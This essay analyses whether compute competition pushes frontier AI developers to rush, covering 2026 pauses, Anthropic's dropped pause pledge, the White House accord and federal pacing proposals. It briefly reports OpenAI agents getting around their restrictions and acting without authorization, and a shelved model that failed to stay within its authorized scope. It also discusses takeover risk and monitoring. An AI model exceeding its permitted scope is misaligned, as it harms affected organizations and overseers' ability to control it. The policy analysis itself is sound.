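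A single developer has even less room to slow down than a country does. Developers often overtake one another, so one that paused for a year would probably fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one. A country can use its lead to slow down only if a common rule covers its own developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes such rules. In its example, which uses illustrative judgments for the figures, the rules reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. It also argues that slower American progress would slow China, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

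More compute lengthens a lead only if the leader gets more of it than its rivals do. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger export controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage amounts to a lead of about 11 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 18 months if it grows fivefold. Anthropic expects the gap to widen as extra compute produces better algorithms, and its target of a 24-month lead looks out of reach otherwise. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a leader with an 11-fold advantage has only about a 77% chance of winning, so it would still have a strong reason to race.

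It's also doubtful that the leader would slow down by itself. According to eWeek, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both open to going somewhat slower if Chinese companies agreed to do the same, which is a different plan from building a lead and then slowing down alone. A government that has spent years telling its companies to stay ahead may also find it hard to tell them when they are far enough ahead to stop.

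### More compute for safety

Safety researchers need chips too. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety experiments take large amounts of compute, and that developers may need more to monitor AI systems while they work. A growing supply of compute can also make it easier for a developer to be cautious. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends a full year on safety research has four times as much compute afterward. It can then follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

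If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but the developer serves no customers for 30 months. A version with 7.5 months of preparation leaves an 8% risk and still gives up about half the value of customer services over the first two years. Companies that have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers couldn't voluntarily adopt either version. Either would also use up most or all of a one-year lead.

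Without a plan like this, extra compute may help capability research more than safety research. In Gan's model, safety research speeds up only when its share of compute rises, so a bigger supply divided the same way doesn't speed it up. Even if the same formula applied to the amount of safety compute, quadrupling the supply would make safety research 1.5 times as fast and capability research twice as fast.

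The shares that people discuss are mostly assumptions, such as Gan's 5%, or promises. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it to 25% once they know the rule works. *The AGI race*, an online overview, describes an OpenAI pledge to devote roughly 20% of its secured compute to alignment over four years. The size of such a pledge depends on which year's compute it covers. If a developer's compute triples every year, 20% of today's total will be less than 1% of the total in three years.

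Compute can also help defenders. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Attackers could have used the model to find the same bugs, so the benefit came from giving it to defenders first. This supports releasing models carefully, and perhaps having a lead over other developers, but it isn't evidence that giving everyone more chips would make computers safer.

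### Counting chips

Advanced AI currently requires huge data centers, which are far easier for inspectors to find than a research team or a piece of software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators collect reports on how data centers are used and approve the riskiest training runs in advance. An international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check each country's rules, and countries without approved rules couldn't import advanced chips. In Plan A, inspectors would count chips and restrict training runs to data centers they had audited.

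Some supporters of the build-out also want this kind of monitoring. In August 2026, the American think tank IFP urged Congress to make sure companies can build data centers in the United States, and urged the government to prepare verification measures with China. In its 2023 post, OpenAI said the most advanced developers might eventually need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

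Monitoring works best when chips are concentrated in a few places, and a larger supply doesn't guarantee that. If inspectors could account for 99% of the world's accelerators, 10,000 could be missing from a supply of one million, while 100,000 could be missing from a supply of 10 million, enough for a much larger secret project. Better algorithms add to the problem by steadily reducing the compute a secret developer would need to match today's training runs.

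Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they also have to know what the chips are used for, and the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from any work that counts toward their safety minimum. A developer that used those chips to improve its models would then have to share the improvements with its rivals. But developers might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

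## What developers have done under commercial pressure

In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short, and cited its competitors. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, all in the middle of a chip shortage. Competition in general explains much of this record. Competition for compute explains less of it, although it could lead developers to take more risk in three ways:

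- A developer that has promised to pay for compute needs revenue, so it may release a model before the model is safe.
- A developer that is short of chips has to divide them among customers, capability research and safety work, and safety may lose out.
- A developer may refuse to slow down because it expects a rival with more capacity to overtake it.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. An earlier confidential draft described $518 billion in spending, about 80% of which was noncancelable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

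Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to spend. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is about 15% of the $70 billion it has committed to pay within a year. Some of that revenue may arrive more than a year out.

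Models less than six months old accounted for more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Prices for existing models also keep falling. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A developer that holds back a new model can therefore lose sales within months.

This is good evidence that Anthropic has a reason to hurry, but not that it has released a model too soon. Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over any they leave out. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says Anthropic is asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI", which describes the incentive well but isn't an example of Anthropic rushing out a model to pay for chips.

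Anthropic can also afford a short pause. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Six weeks without revenue would cost it about $7.8 billion at the third quarter's rate, or 6% of those reserves. According to Anthropic (2026), its stock offering closed on November 20 with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

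A year-long pause would be much harder. If many customers left for newer models elsewhere, Anthropic would have to pay most of that year's $70 billion bill from savings, and larger bills would follow. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. Compute commitments are therefore a strong reason to avoid a long pause but only a weak reason to avoid one of a few weeks.

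Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to release a model. According to its prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders also control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But they own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have made nonbinding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, so the share price affects both their charitable plans and their own wealth.

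### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

Safety researchers have competed for chips and lost at least once. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

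Competition for compute is a good explanation for the broken promise, because OpenAI's products and its larger models needed the same chips, but it may not be the whole explanation. The team had probably also lost much of its influence because its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023.

In 2026 the shortage affected customers through Anthropic's limits on Claude Code. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that when capacity runs short, Anthropic must limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute. None of those options takes chips from safety researchers. Safety researchers may still have lost some, but the published breakdown of Anthropic's spending doesn't separate safety from other research, so it can't be used to check.

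OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved resources toward safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in August. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. If "dozens" means about 50, the total is roughly 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

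If a developer published every quarter the share of compute it gives to safety research, outsiders could see whether that share falls when chips are short. They would also need a clear definition of safety research, since developers can label a lot of ordinary product work that way.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor and Transformer both covered the change.

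This is strong evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually cautious and still decided that it couldn't keep this promise alone. It is weaker evidence about compute, because the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, and a rival could catch up through better methods or more chips.

Anthropic describes the same pressure to investors, saying its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones. It also says its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

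In one of the warnings, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it computing capacity and have AI models of their own, could favor their own products when deciding who gets capacity. A short pause wouldn't obviously make that risk worse, because Anthropic has already reserved much of its compute for years and can generally keep it as long as it pays, even if it stops training. A long pause could still leave it without the revenue or credit it would need to book the next data center.

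### Pauses and a shelved model

The table lists the main times OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in the second half of 2026. Several involved reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it does.

| Developer | Date | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Announced August 18 | RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
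| Anthropic | Announced August 31 | Riskier RL training, and outside tests of its models' hacking ability | Several weeks for the RL training |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Reported September 28 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Announced November 30 | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

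OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents got around their restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A company in that position has commercial reasons to stop, because those organizations could sue, governments could step in, and customers might leave. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet caused harm.

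The pauses were also limited. OpenAI went on serving customers, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it restarted its largest planned training run. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it used the September pause to find and repair weaknesses in its research systems. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, 11 days of all its compute would cost about $1.5 billion, and the pause affected only part of that compute. The lost time may have mattered more than the money. OpenAI said the pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

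OpenAI probably made a larger sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI told investors in October that sales growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It put annualized revenue at $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the Journal's report, and thezvi later judged it clearly the best model available.

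OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, so the need for revenue and the fear of a rival don't decide everything. But rising revenue may have made it easier to wait, since a developer whose current model is selling well can more easily do without the next one. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, and by late October thezvi was already looking ahead to GPT-6.2. A developer with an old model and large bills to pay would be a harder test of whether a company will hold back a model under commercial pressure.

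OpenAI also put off its stock offering. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that it was holding off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial reason, which is that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic. Both reasons could be true. OpenAI was still raising money privately.

### A delay without an incident

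Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that a developer can slow down before something goes wrong. Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment before it trained its next model, and he said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. In October, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay suggests Anthropic will do somewhat more than that on its own.

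Anthropic could lose the lead during a six-week delay, since the leader changes often. But its smaller research projects are continuing, and at its recent rate of growth, its compute will increase by about a fifth in those six weeks. It also expected SpaceX to deliver the last of its rented capacity in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Waiting sets a developer back less when more chips are about to arrive, though Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason for the delay.

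Slowing down may even please investors. Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues in UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that each more capable model costs more to build, so a slower race could make it easier for investors to see how a developer will become profitable. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, since an analyst at Yorkville Ives began recommending the stock that day and MSCI added Anthropic to an index. If the delay continues past January, the effect on sales might not appear until the second half of 2027.

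Pressure from employees may be another cause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Developers compete for researchers as well as chips, so a company that ignores these fears could lose people it needs. Amodei confirmed some of the reporting and said Anthropic had also delayed its release schedule for frontier models.

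Anthropic announced a second restriction in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei also proposed a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The difference roughly indicates how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, although Amodei called the 14 days a first step. It doesn't measure competition for chips, because a developer that waits keeps its compute and loses only time.

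### Trying to slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a pause, but didn't ask for a pause itself. Their account is good evidence of competitive pressure because they work under it, but the statement doesn't mention chips or compute commitments.

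Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and international cooperation. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could accept on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

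On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast developers improve their models or how much of their compute they use to do it. Better safety work could still reduce the risk, though Gan calculates that racing developers would offset 26–34% of the gain by going faster.

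Competition in general can explain why the companies accepted audits but no speed limit. Audits burden all of them, whereas a speed limit could decide which of them wins. The law is another obstacle, because a court might treat competitors that agree to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Huamani and Chan name two more obstacles, President Trump's opposition and foreign competition.

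### The November proposals

On November 30, Amodei proposed federal rules that would bind every developer at or near the frontier. They include risk assessments before training, independent audits, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a deliberate limit on the pace of the most powerful models. To enforce the limit on pace, a law could restrict the compute a developer uses to improve its models. It could also forbid developers from training or releasing models above a given capability level until they have suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method.

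A legal cap on research compute would give a developer at the cap less reason to outbid rivals for chips, although it could still want chips to serve customers. If the law set capability thresholds instead, developers would still compete for the chips they needed to reach each threshold first.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as developers prove their safeguards. They suggest tracking progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Larger pre-training runs improve perplexity fairly predictably, so a limit based on it would restrict what a developer could gain from more pre-training compute. But perplexity could miss gains from post-training, like those behind GPT-5. Pachocki also acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity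 differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

OpenAI wants common standards so that developers that take longer to test their models don't lose to those that hurry. Amodei goes further and would let the government block training or releases. Altman and Brockman don't say what the government's role should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Critics see self-interest in these proposals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture explanation. He argues that companies usually capture regulators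 slowly and in private, while the debate over AI is happening in the open and much of the public is wary of the industry.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang also rejects the call for a slowdown. Nvidia could sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer models, so it has a direct interest in fast progress. The company had signed the September accord, which doesn't limit how many chips developers can buy.

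Ya Libnan notes that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. Anthropic will next decide in January whether to start pre-training or extend the delay. By then it expects to be paying SpaceX for all the capacity it has rented, whether or not it has a new model to train.
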